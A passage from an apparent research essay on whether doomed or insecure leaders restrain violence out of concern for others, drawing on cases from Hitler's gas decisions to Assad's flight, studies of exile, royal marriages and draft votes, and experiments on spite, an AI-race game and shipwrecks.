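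Hitler had considered using gas more than once. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, briefed him on supplies. In testimony reproduced by the Mazal Library, Ambros said Hitler was disappointed that, for most agents, stocks and output met less than half of the general staff's requirements. HistoryNet reports a theory that Speer brought Ambros along to talk Hitler out of using tabun, and that Ambros let Hitler believe the Allies could retaliate in kind. In fact, Allied scientists did not yet know that tabun existed.

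The idea of gas warfare returned in August 1944. Ambros testified that Goebbels, Bormann and Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation, favoured it (record published by PHDN). In February 1945 Goebbels urged Hitler to leave the Geneva Convention and fight on regardless of any international agreement. Speer told the Nuremberg court that Hitler had endorsed the proposal but that the military leaders' resistance defeated it (transcript at the Nuremberg Trials Project). Speer had heard this second-hand from Goebbels's state secretary.

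The generals had good reasons to object. They pointed to Allied air superiority, which left German cities open to retaliation, according to the report of Speer's testimony in Papers Past's *War Crime Trials*. At Nuremberg, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, gave another reason, the German army's dependence on horses. Horses moved most of its supplies, and an Allied gas attack would have crippled its transport, as Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* explains.

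Fear of retaliation explains German restraint well up to the winter of 1944–45, while Hitler still had cities and an army to protect. It explains much less in the last weeks, when he was ordering the destruction of those cities' waterworks. By then, lack of means mattered more. The Red Army had overrun the main tabun factory in Silesia, and the air force had hardly any fuel. Speer also claimed to have restricted production by cutting off supplies to the gas factories. But the army still had gas shells and guns to fire them, and it used scarce transport to move chemical stocks out of the enemy's reach.

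Disobedience cannot be the whole explanation either, because there is no known final order to use gas. Hitler may have held back because gas would no longer have changed anything, or because he hoped until late April that the Allies would quarrel and let him make a separate peace. Some writers suggest that he hated gas because British gas shells had temporarily blinded him in 1918, although his regime murdered millions of people with it. Concern for the victims is the least likely explanation. Speer and Ambros both claimed credit for restraining him, but they were defendants when they did so.

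### Iraq, 1991

Saddam Hussein used mustard and nerve agents against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. By January 1991 Iraq had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin. In a recording from that month, which the CIA's Iraq Survey Group published in 2004, Saddam told his subordinates to have the chemical and biological weapons ready, but to use them on Israeli and Saudi cities only in case of great necessity.

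Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that missile commanders had standing authority to fire if the enemy destroyed Baghdad with nuclear weapons. In some accounts, the authority also applied if coalition troops marched on the capital or if the commanders lost contact with the leadership. The accounts conflict, and the officials had reasons to make the programme sound defensive. But if the instructions existed, Iraq kept them secret, so they could not have deterred anyone. They look more like a plan for revenge after the regime had gone.

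Nobody tested them, because the coalition stopped its advance after four days of ground fighting and left Saddam in power. Its soldiers met no confirmed chemical or biological attack. The usual explanation is that Saddam feared retaliation. President George H. W. Bush had warned him of the strongest possible response if he used such weapons, sponsored terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields. Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, later said that using them against such an enemy would have been unwise. But Saddam burned the oilfields despite the same warning, so he must have thought either that Bush would respond differently to gas or that gas would help him less than burning the oilfields did.

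Saddam's response to the uprising after the Gulf War is strong evidence that he had little concern for human life. In March 1991 rebels seized most of Iraq's provinces, and for a few weeks he was in more danger of a violent death than he had been during the war. The Iraq Survey Group reported that his helicopters dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on rebels around Karbala. The officials in charge preferred sarin to mustard because it would be harder for foreigners to detect afterwards. The bombs worked badly, and the army crushed the revolt mainly by conventional means.

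So Iraq does not belong on a list of regimes that refrained. Saddam held back against an enemy that could destroy him, but he used gas on people who could not retaliate, when using it might have saved him. An indifferent leader in the model would do the same. When American troops came to remove Saddam in 2003, he no longer had the choice, because Iraq had destroyed its usable weapons stocks years before.

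### Libya and Syria

Muammar Gaddafi had agreed to give up his chemical weapons in 2003. When the revolt against him began in February 2011, Libya had destroyed its declared bombs and about half of its mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs. Roughly eleven tonnes remained in containers at a desert depot because the machine used to destroy it had broken down. Mustard in a container is of little use in battle, but Gaddafi had also hidden several hundred filled artillery shells from the inspectors. The government that replaced him declared the shells after his death.

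Gaddafi refused exile and vowed to die in Libya. He left Tripoli in August, spent two months moving between hiding places in the besieged city of Sirte, and kept calling for resistance until rebels killed him on 20 October. It isn't clear that he ever accepted that he had lost. Until the summer he had shells and troops to fire them, but NATO aircraft were overhead and a gas attack would have brought harsher intervention. By late September his enemies controlled the area around the depot. Fear of retaliation, and later lack of means, are enough to explain why he didn't use gas. He showed little sign of concern for others, having promised to hunt down his opponents house by house, and his artillery shelled the city of Misrata for months.

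Bashar al-Assad's flight from Syria is the most recent example. Syria gave up some 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical weapons and ingredients after 2013, but international investigators found that its air force used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Nobody outside the regime knew what it still had when rebels took Aleppo at the end of November 2024. Israel was worried enough to bomb suspected chemical sites as soon as the government fell. In 2025 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the worldwide ban, estimated that it might have more than a hundred sites to inspect.

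Assad lost the country in eleven days. His soldiers abandoned their positions, often without fighting, so by the end he could hardly count on anyone to fire a chemical shell. He could also escape to Russia. On 8 December he flew from Damascus to a Russian air base and then to Moscow, having reportedly misled even close relatives and aides about his plans. He had no record of sparing Syrians, and he left behind many of the people who had served him, so the prospect of exile explains why he didn't use chemical weapons better than concern for others does. Once he had accepted that Damascus would fall, a massacre would have gained him nothing and might have antagonised Russia.

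Two other cases are relevant but add little evidence. In May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, in its war with a rival paramilitary force. The army denied it. Its commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, had lost most of the capital but still had a government and large territories, so he was threatened but not doomed. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran and killed many of its senior commanders. Iran had uranium enriched close to weapons grade but no known bomb, so its leaders did not face a decision about whether to use one.

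### Britain's letters of last resort

British prime ministers must decide in advance whether to kill millions of people when their own country is beyond saving. The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008) describes how each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commanders of Britain's four nuclear-missile submarines, and each submarine keeps its copy in a safe. The commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British state and killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to stand in. The options are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and joining an allied navy. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so nobody else knows what any prime minister wrote.

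By the time a commander read the letter, deterrence would have failed. Retaliation could not bring back anyone in Britain, and most of the people it killed would have had no say in the attack. Retaliation might protect surviving allies from the aggressor. The other reasons to retaliate are punishment and the feeling that a threat, once made, should be carried out.

James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said after leaving office that he would have retaliated even if Britain had already been destroyed, but that if he had lived, he could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, defence secretary in the 1960s, was one of the ministers who would have had to decide if the prime minister was dead. He said after leaving office that in exercises at a bunker in High Wycombe he pretended to authorise the bombers to attack, but had privately decided that he would not do so in a real war.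 According to the American Prospect, he had to keep this secret to keep his job.

Healey's secrecy shows why prime ministers' public statements reveal little about what they would do. Britain's deterrent works only if an enemy thinks the prime minister might use it. When an MP asked Theresa May in 2016 whether she would authorise a nuclear strike that could kill a hundred thousand innocent people, she said yes, but she could hardly have given any other answer.

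Callaghan and Healey served in the same governments and, as far as anyone knows, neither was spiteful. Yet Callaghan would have ordered the killing of millions of strangers for no benefit to his own people, and Healey would not have. Both were safe when they imagined their deaths, and neither faced the disgrace or punishment that a doomed leader does. Their disagreement at least suggests that an ordinary, conscientious politician could make either choice.

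### How much so few cases can show

Hitler, Gaddafi and Assad all still had chemical weapons when they fell, and none used them for revenge. Three cases are too few to show that such leaders usually hold back, because even if each had a 50% chance of using the weapons, there would be a one in eight chance that none did. Their situations also differed greatly, and historians cannot show that concern for others restrained any of them.

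Their restraint is stronger evidence against spite than it is evidence of concern for others. Gas had almost no chance of keeping Hitler in power in April 1945, or Assad in his last days. Spite was the only reason left to use it, and these men, though cruel, mostly held back. To tell indifference from concern, we would need a ruler who had a real chance of saving himself by killing outsiders and could not be punished further for trying. The closest case is Saddam in March 1991, who used gas, though against his own citizens.

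No leader with a usable nuclear arsenal is known to have faced certain personal ruin. Richard Nixon faced disgrace and perhaps prison when he resigned in August 1974, but his successor pardoned him within a month. Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later said he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order. Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan resigned in 2008 to avoid impeachment and went to live in London. A court sentenced him to death eleven years later, when he was safely abroad. The army, which controls Pakistan's bombs, stayed in place throughout.

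Mikhail Gorbachev lost more than the other leaders in this section: his office, his party and his country. In August 1991 plotters held him at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. He survived the coup, but by December the Soviet Union was dissolving. He handed control of the nuclear weapons to his rival, Boris Yeltsin, and retired in Moscow with a pension. He had no reason to expect execution, and a nuclear threat could not have restored what he had lost.

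## Statistical studies of leaders and lawmakers

Nixon and Gorbachev gave up power without much reason to fear for their lives. Historical cases cannot show how much this safety matters in general, or whether having relatives to worry about makes leaders more careful. Researchers have studied these questions using data on hundreds of rulers and legislators, often by examining events that changed what a leader stood to lose.

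### Punishment after office

*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans 2010) presents a formal model of leaders who can either fight or make concessions. In the model, leaders concede more readily if the result has little effect on their hold on office and if losing office isn't very dangerous. Debs and Goemans report that the model correctly predicts which kinds of non-democratic government get into wars. It could also explain why democracies rarely fight each other, since elected leaders usually fare well after losing power.

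But a military junta differs from an elected government in many ways besides the fate of its former leaders, so comparing types of government can't isolate the effect of punishment. Better evidence would come from an event that suddenly made losing power more dangerous for some leaders and not for others.

Krcmaric (2014) argues in a conference paper, *The Price of Justice*, that the arrest of Augusto Pinochet was such an event. British police arrested the former Chilean dictator in London in October 1998, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes. Until then, even rulers responsible for mass murder could expect to live undisturbed abroad. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 and settled in Saudi Arabia, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti moved to the French Riviera in 1986.

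Charles Taylor of Liberia gave up power in 2003 in return for a safe home in Nigeria, whose president promised not to hand him over to a court. Western governments and human rights groups then put pressure on Nigeria, and President George W. Bush refused to meet its president until he gave Taylor up. Nigeria did so in 2006, and Taylor received a fifty-year sentence. A host country gains little from sheltering a fallen ruler, so even mild pressure may persuade its government to hand him over.

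Krcmaric compares leaders whose governments had carried out a mass killing, meaning the intentional killing of at least 1,000 civilians, with leaders whose governments had not. Only the killers had reason to fear foreign courts. His data contain 5,257 yearly observations of leaders from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the killers were about seven times less likely than the others to go into exile in a given year, while the rate for the others hardly changed. A statistical test for the sharpest break in the killers' exile rate, run without specifying a date in advance, placed the break at 1997, the last year before the arrest.

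Exile is rare, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Within Krcmaric's margins of error, a mass killing could have reduced the odds of exile after 1998 by anywhere from a third to nearly 100%. Krcmaric also tested whether leaders who ordered massacres after Pinochet's arrest were unusually reckless and would have refused exile anyway, and found no sign of it.

Krcmaric then uses 362 conflicts between a government and a rebel group to test whether the loss of safe exile prolonged civil wars. After 1998, a conflict was about half as likely to end at any given time if the government's leader had a mass killing on his record. Before 1998, the estimated reduction was about a fifth and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two periods could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the arrest lengthened wars is therefore weaker than the evidence that it discouraged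 exile, which is fairly good.

Bashar al-Assad still found refuge in 2024, but in Russia, which Western governments could not pressure as they had pressured Nigeria.

In the model introduced earlier, leaders who flee when they can and fight when they can't may still care about others. At the odds used there, a leader with a safe family and a λ of 2 accepts defeat if a modest exile is on offer, and gambles if it isn't. This leader would die to spare the family an even chance of death, yet would look purely selfish in Krcmaric's data. His results imply only that few of these rulers cared so much about others that their own fate had no effect on their choice. They were probably less caring than most, since each had presided over the killing of at least a thousand civilians.

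### Leaders who get the blame for a war

Leaders may face punishment from courts abroad, from their own supporters for losing, and from the enemy after it wins. Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, argues that the threats from supporters and the enemy are worst for leaders who bear responsibility for the war. A leader who started a bad war can't blame a predecessor for it and settle, as a newcomer could.

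To test this, Prorok took a random sample of 102 pairs of governments and rebel groups that were at war between 1980 and 2010, and identified all 479 of their leaders. She counted leaders as responsible for the war if they were in charge when it began or had close political or family ties to the person who was. As expected, these leaders were more likely than others to be punished after doing badly in the war.

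Responsible leaders were also slower to make peace. In an otherwise typical year, a war had a 14.3% chance of ending if neither side had a responsible leader, 7.3% if one side did and 4.8% if both did. The 14.3% figure rests on little evidence, because only 49 of the 1,038 yearly observations involved no responsible leader. Among leaders who were in power when a war ended, the estimated chance of conceding on a central war aim was 61% for newcomers and 15% for responsible leaders.

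Responsible leaders also had more extreme results. They had a 68% chance of either achieving all their aims or suffering total military defeat, compared with 19% for newcomers. Gambling for resurrection should produce this pattern, because a leader who turns down a compromise may win outright or lose everything.

Devotion to a cause would also produce this pattern. People who start a rebellion may believe in it more than those who inherit it, and might refuse to compromise even if nobody threatened them. Prorok answers this objection with an example from Angola. Jonas Savimbi, the founder of the rebel movement UNITA, stayed away from the capital during the peace processes of the 1990s because he feared assassination or prison, and both agreements collapsed. After soldiers killed him in 2002, Paulo Lukamba Gato took over. Gato had always been one of UNITA's hardliners, but he soon accepted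 a settlement that Savimbi had rejected.

Gato's change of course suggests that belief in the cause was not the only obstacle to a settlement. But government troops were advancing on him, and UNITA could continue as a political party, so even a true believer had good reasons to settle. One case also can't show whether leaders in the other 101 conflicts acted from fear or conviction. Jefferson Davis's motives in 1865 are similarly hard to separate, because surrender would end his cause and he had reason to fear a trial.

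### Marriages between royal houses

For centuries, European rulers married their children into rival families, often hoping to end or prevent a war. If concern for relatives restrains leaders, these marriages should have made war less likely. *A Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) tested this for the Christian monarchies of Europe from 1495 to 1918. It followed 865 pairs of countries for a total of 88,434 years, and the two countries were at war in 4% of those years.

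Benzell and Cooke also built a family tree of living royals, linking each person to their parents, children, siblings and spouse. The distance between two rulers is the smallest number of links between them. If one king's daughter is married to another king's son, the distance is three: king to daughter, daughter to husband, and husband to father.

A simple comparison shows no consistent relationship between this distance and war. However, kings often arranged a marriage because they feared a war, so the closely connected pairs included many natural enemies, which could hide a peaceful effect of close ties.

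Benzell and Cooke found a way around the problem in the work of the humanist Erasmus, who wrote in 1516 that marriages can't secure a perpetual peace because the bond breaks when one of the couple dies. Deaths in childbirth or from fever have nothing to do with diplomacy. They identified 274 people whose deaths broke the shortest connection between two rulers, then excluded twelve whose deaths might have had political causes, including a duke killed by a cannonball.

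In the five years after one of the remaining deaths, the yearly chance of war between the two countries rose by about 1.65 percentage points, roughly two-fifths of the usual 4%. Wars that had already begun also became more likely to continue. If the rulers' only connection was as close as a marriage between their children, losing it would raise the chance of war by 9.2 points. *Family ties* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, gives 9.5 points.

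The deaths of close relatives who did not connect the two rulers had no such effect, so grief or confusion at court is an unlikely explanation. But war was already somewhat more common just before the connecting relative died. Benzell and Cooke suggest that the dying relatives may have been too ill to act as go-betweens, or that historians may have dated some wars from early skirmishes that would have come to nothing had the relative lived. They can't confirm either explanation.

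#### Affection, messages or inheritance

A royal marriage might keep the peace through more than affection. A princess at a foreign court could pass on messages, calm a quarrel or spy. Catherine, a daughter of the Habsburg ruler Ferdinand, married the king of Poland and regularly reported to her father on her husband's dealings with Muscovy. A ruler might also hesitate to ruin a country that his grandchildren could inherit, which resembles Olson's argument about kings with heirs.

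A married daughter could also serve as a hostage. This explanation requires the king to have some attachment to her, because a hostage nobody wants back gives no protection. The other explanations would work even if he felt nothing for her. The AEA summary leaves open whether concern for relatives was the most important reason for the peace.

Rulers who shared a grandparent were at war about 2.3 percentage points more often than unrelated rulers, although this difference is not statistically significant. This result for blood relatives counts against the idea that family affection alone made rulers less likely to fight each other. Cousins could have rival claims to the same throne, which may have outweighed any affection between them.

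Wilhelm II of Germany and George V of Britain were first cousins, both grandsons of Queen Victoria, and Nicholas II of Russia was married to one of her granddaughters. In 1914, Wilhelm and Nicholas exchanged desperate telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky", but still went to war. As he signed the mobilisation order, Wilhelm complained that his cousins had betrayed him. He appealed to Victoria's authority rather than to love between cousins, saying, "If my grandmother had been alive, she would never have allowed it."

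Benzell and Cooke's study is therefore good evidence that family ties through living relatives reduced war, but only weak evidence that affection was the reason. As Benzell and Cooke note, European monarchs of this period faced little personal risk even when they lost a war. Rulers who expect to survive can more easily consider their relatives, so the finding may not apply to doomed leaders.

### Legislators with sons

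Conscription is a cleaner test of affection, because a son in the army can't carry messages to the enemy or inherit the enemy's kingdom. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) studies votes on the draft in the US Congress during the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War. The draft took sons but not daughters, and a child's sex is largely a matter of chance. Legislators with a draft-age son should therefore be much like legislators with a daughter of the same age, except that their son might have to fight.

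The main comparison covers 103 votes and 1,427 legislators, and controls for each legislator's number of children and sons. On average, legislators supported conscription in 58% of votes. Having a draft-age son reduced this support by 7 to 11 percentage points, while belonging to the president's party raised it by 11 points. On matters unrelated to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons voted no differently from the rest, so they had not simply become more dovish.

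The effect ended once sons were too old to be drafted. Among legislators with one son, those whose son had just passed the upper age limit were about 19 points more likely to support the draft than those whose son was just below it. A daughter's age made no difference. McGuirk and colleagues also followed the same legislators over time and found that their support rose by about 12.5 points in the year after their youngest son passed the limit.

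McGuirk and colleagues conclude from this recovery that private interest, rather than new information, drove the legislators' votes. If fear for a son had led legislators to learn more about what conscription did to families in general, they would have had reason to keep opposing it after their own son was safe.

Economists call a parent's fear that their child will die a "private interest" because the legislators put their own families before their voters, but in the terms used here it is residual concern. Part of the motive may have been more selfish, since a politician might have to call in favours to get a son out of combat. Still, this study offers the clearest statistical evidence that concern for another person can change a political decision about war.

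Voters may even have removed some legislators from office for protecting their sons. During the First World War, when the draft was fairly popular, members with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War, when the draft had become unpopular, this disadvantage had disappeared. Members may not have foreseen the electoral risk when they voted.

But the sacrifice was usually small, and so was the danger. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had a 0.2% chance of dying in battle. A single vote was also unlikely to decide whether he had to go. Even so, they calculate that if every member had had a child at risk, supporters of conscription would have lost 30 of the 88 votes they won. One of these was the Senate's rejection of a 1970 proposal that would have effectively ended the draft.

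The legislators' concern was also very narrow. Members became more willing to let the army call up other people's sons once their own were too old to be drafted, so fearing for their own children had not given them much lasting concern for the children of strangers.

### Presidents in their last term

A president who can't run again resembles a doomed leader in one respect, because pleasing voters will no longer keep them in office. If concern for the country or their place in history were enough to restrain presidents, losing the chance of reelection should make little difference to how they behave.

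Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2014), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, examined 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war. However, recessions made leaders more likely to start a dispute only if they could still run again, which suggests that some hoped a foreign quarrel would distract voters from the economy.

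Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability*, using conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001. Two democracies are generally less likely to fight each other than other pairs of countries are, but Conconi and colleagues found that this did not hold for democracies whose leaders had reached their term limit. The pattern also differed between leaders' last terms and the terms just before, as expected if the hope of re-election had restrained them.

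These results suggest that voters restrained leaders and that private conscience did not fully replace that restraint. But leaders who start disputes may still care about the nation or their reputation. A president who no longer needs votes may feel free to confront a country they consider dangerous, and one who wants to be remembered may prefer a bold policy to a quiet one.

Final-term presidents have one less reason to be careful, but they also don't face the ruin that gives doomed leaders reason to be desperate. They leave by the rules, and leaving that way ended badly for only about 8% of the leaders in Goemans's data. Most can expect a pension, and often a successor from their own party.

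### Desperate states and foreign civilians

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, studied desperation more directly, though in states rather than individual leaders. Using data on wars between states since the early nineteenth century, he found two main reasons why governments deliberately harm enemy civilians. Some want to annex territory and see its inhabitants as a threat. Others are stuck in a long war of attrition with heavy losses, and hope that attacking civilians will bring victory or save their own soldiers' lives.

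In wars of attrition, democracies were, if anything, more likely than other states to target civilians, perhaps because their leaders had to answer to voters for their own side's casualties. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War contributed to mass hunger, and American aircraft burned Japanese cities in 1945. American leaders, who did not expect to lose the war against Japan, let alone face execution, wanted to win sooner and with fewer American deaths.

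This makes Downes's work poor evidence of what personal ruin does to a leader, but useful evidence about whom a leader's concern protects. A president who cares about the nation's soldiers has a stronger reason to bomb enemy cities than one who does not care how many soldiers die. When the nation's interests conflict with those of outsiders, a leader's greater concern for the nation can mean more harm to outsiders. McGuirk and colleagues found concern that was limited to the family, while leaders' concern in the wars Downes studied was often limited to their own nation.

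### The missing comparison

Krcmaric and Prorok studied many leaders who were in real danger, but they did not measure whom those leaders loved. Benzell and Cooke could trace family ties, and McGuirk and colleagues knew the ages of legislators' children, but the kings and legislators they studied had little to fear for themselves. A direct test would compare rulers who faced the same threat but had different families, such as those with young children at home and those with grown children settled abroad. The data set on national leaders that both Krcmaric and Prorok use records what happened to leaders after they lost power, but not where their children were.

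That information would not solve the whole problem. Rulers may send their children abroad because they already plan to follow them, and their families' safety would then appear to have caused a peaceful exit they had already chosen. Researchers would need something that changes what a ruler has to lose but does not depend on the ruler's plans, such as the sex of a child or a death from fever.

Family ties might also have the opposite effect on a leader in danger. A dictator whose relatives would face prosecution after his fall, as the Mubaraks and Bongos did, may think he can protect his son only by winning. He could then prolong a war out of the same affection that led legislators to oppose conscription.

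Even a perfect study would produce an average, which can be a poor guide to individual rulers because they differ greatly. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania lived modestly and retired voluntarily in 1985, while Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire stole on a huge scale and fled in 1997, when rebels were about to take his capital.

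## Experiments and observations on people who are losing or near death

Experiments on spite, losing and legacy mostly involve students or paid volunteers, who risk only a few pounds or dollars. Records from shipwrecks and from an online game about to be erased cover people who could see an end coming, but none of them ruled a country.

### Paying to make other people poorer

Experiments in which people pay to destroy other people's money are the best evidence that σ, the weight on spite in the model introduced earlier, can be above zero. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) ran one of the first, in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* According to Reason (2002), groups of four people started with nearly equal amounts of money and played a computerised gambling game. During the game, two of the four received extra cash, and everyone knew it. Players could then anonymously "burn" other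 players' money, but only by giving up some of their own. Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners* says that 62% of players did so.

A 10% increase in the price of burning other players' money usually reduced burning by less than 10%. The richest players lost the most, but Zizzo and Oswald found that many burners, especially those who had missed out on the extra cash, also cared whether the others deserved their money. Some of the burning was therefore a protest against unfairness rather than pleasure in doing harm.

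In the "joy-of-destruction" game in Abbink and Sadrieh's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), two players receive the same amount of money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. In one version, a computer also destroyed money at random, so victims could not tell whether their partner was responsible, and players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. When victims could see who had done it, destruction soon became rare. Abbink and Sadrieh, quoted in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016), attribute the decline to fear of retaliation.

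Later experiments have confirmed that such behaviour is common, though usually not the majority choice. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people took about 30% of their opportunities to destroy someone else's earnings. The figure was 34% in joy-of-destruction games and 23% in money-burning games, where players may start with unequal amounts. It reached 60% in "vendetta" games, in which two players take turns to steal from each other at a cost to themselves, but only three studies used these. People destroyed less when others could observe them. In the joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, they also destroyed less often when it cost them something. Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals had inflated the figures by favouring studies that showed more antisocial behaviour.

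These percentages count decisions rather than people, and not every act of destruction is spiteful. Both players in a joy-of-destruction game choose at once, so some may destroy only because they expect the other to. Still, a ruler already facing execution by an enemy has less reason to fear revenge than a secure ruler does. The hidden version of the game, in which players can't retaliate, is therefore the closer comparison for doomed leaders, and people destroyed more in it than in the open version.

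#### Scarcity and spite

Few of these participants were in trouble. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, ran the joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders in southern Namibia, who depend on shared grazing land. Geology makes one part of the region much less productive than the other. Herders from the poorer area destroyed their partner's money about twice as often as those from the richer one.

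In another game, where everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund, herders from the poorer area contributed about as much as the others. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when there is plenty to gain but become spiteful when there is nothing to gain and they fear falling behind. A leader in a lost war is in the second situation. But the herders had lived with scarcity for years, so the study is better evidence about long hardship than about sudden ruin. The two areas may also differ in ways other than their soil.

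### Falling behind in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied people who were losing a technological race. They recruited volunteers online, paired them, and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

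A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen it. For a winner who had always done so, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers could not suffer a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. They also expected players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

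The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in analyses that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The main analysis covered 338 participants.

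The payoffs help to explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival chooses unsafe development every time. A player who stays safe throughout loses and earns 5.4 points. A player who matches the rival draws and earns 68 points, but loses them all if there is a setback. Those points are worth 27.2 on average if the chance of a setback is 60%, and 6.8 if it is 90%. Losing safely earns so little that even a gamble with a 90% chance of failure is better, much as a gamble is for an indifferent leader who expects execution. If both players had stayed safe, each would have earned 59 points.

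#### What went with unsafe play

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players' odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly twice as high when their rival had just chosen it. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimate applies only to rounds that followed a safe choice by both players, and it is statistically significant in one version of the main analysis but not in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, the estimate reverses, with those further ahead taking slightly more risks. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, neither the rival's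 last choice nor the player's position was quite statistically significant. Because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, these patterns don't prove causation.

Fernández Domingos and Han then used an evolutionary model, in which players imitate successful strategies, to see which strategies would spread. At a maximum risk of 10%, the best strategy was always to choose unsafe development. At 60%, it was to start with an unsafe choice and then copy the rival. At 90%, it was to start with a safe choice and then copy the rival. The model fitted the participants' behaviour best when it included a lot of randomness, so it shows how copying could persist but is weak evidence that people reasoned this way.

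The experiment's most important feature for judging residual concern is that the risk fell only on the player who took it. A setback harmed neither the rival nor anyone outside the game, so somebody who cared deeply about humanity had no more reason to play safely than somebody who cared about no one. The results suggest that people will risk their own winnings to avoid losing to a reckless rival, but they can't show whether the same people would risk other people's lives. In games where policy experts play governments racing to build AI, the imagined risk is at least shared.

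### The last days of a game world

When a company finishes testing an online game, it may delete everything the players have built. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) used such a deletion to study how people behave when their actions no longer have lasting consequences. The game was ArcheAge, a Korean medieval fantasy in which players fight, trade, farm and build houses. Its makers supplied the complete records of a test with 81,174 players, which ran for about eleven weeks and ended in February 2012.

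Most players did not turn violent as the end approached. ArcheAge treats killing a character of one's own race as murder and penalises it. Murders were common relative to permitted killings at the start, when players were trying out the combat system, then declined and rose again in the last third of the test. Only 334 players, 0.4% of everyone who took part, committed a murder in the final two weeks, though the share among those still playing was higher because many had stopped by then. Some of the 334 had been killing throughout the test, while others became much more violent near the end.

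The players who stayed until the end also became more sociable on their last day. They sent more messages and formed more groups, and group conversations stayed as friendly as before or became friendlier. But they stopped completing quests and strengthening their characters. Scheffler and his critics might both find support here, because the long-term projects lost their point while the players still enjoyed each other's company. Players also made more items on the last day. Kang and colleagues think players were willing to risk failure because failing no longer had consequences.

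Players who left before the end behaved worse than those who stayed until the deletion. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions most likely to increase sharply on the early leavers' last day, but 48th for those who stayed. A doomed leader is more like the early leavers in one respect, because the world will go on after the leader is gone. The players who stayed were all about to lose everything together, and nobody would be left to enjoy what they had lost.

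But the early leavers chose to go, and many were probably already bored or annoyed with the game, so leaving may not have caused their aggression. No player was facing real death, and those who stayed knew that the company would probably run another test and then launch the game, where they could meet again.

### Captains, crew and passengers

In a shipwreck, the danger is real and the captain is supposed to put others first. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) uses records of more than 15,000 people in 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011. Its main results exclude the Titanic and the Lusitania because earlier research had concentrated on them. The working paper version, *Every man for himself*, gives the survival rates.

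| Group | 16 shipwrecks | Titanic |
|---|---|---|
| Crew, including captains | 61% | 24% |
| Captains | 44% (7 of 16) | 0% (1 captain) |
| Male passengers | 37% | 17% |
| Female passengers | 27% | 75% |
| Children (nine of the 16 ships) | 15% | 51% |

The Titanic was exceptional among shipwrecks. Elinder and Erixson compared people within each ship and found that crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and women were 16.7 points less likely than men. They conclude that most people try to save themselves.

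Survival rates are an indirect measure of motives, however. Crew members know the ship and hear of the danger early, and strong people find it easier to climb a tilting deck or stay afloat in rough water. Efforts to save women and children first can also fail. When the ferry Princess Victoria sank off Northern Ireland in 1953, a lifeboat filled mostly with women and children smashed against the hull and threw everyone into the sea. None of the 31 women on the ferry survived. Witnesses described passengers and crew helping each other to reach the deck and the boats, so the death toll does not by itself show that the men abandoned the women.

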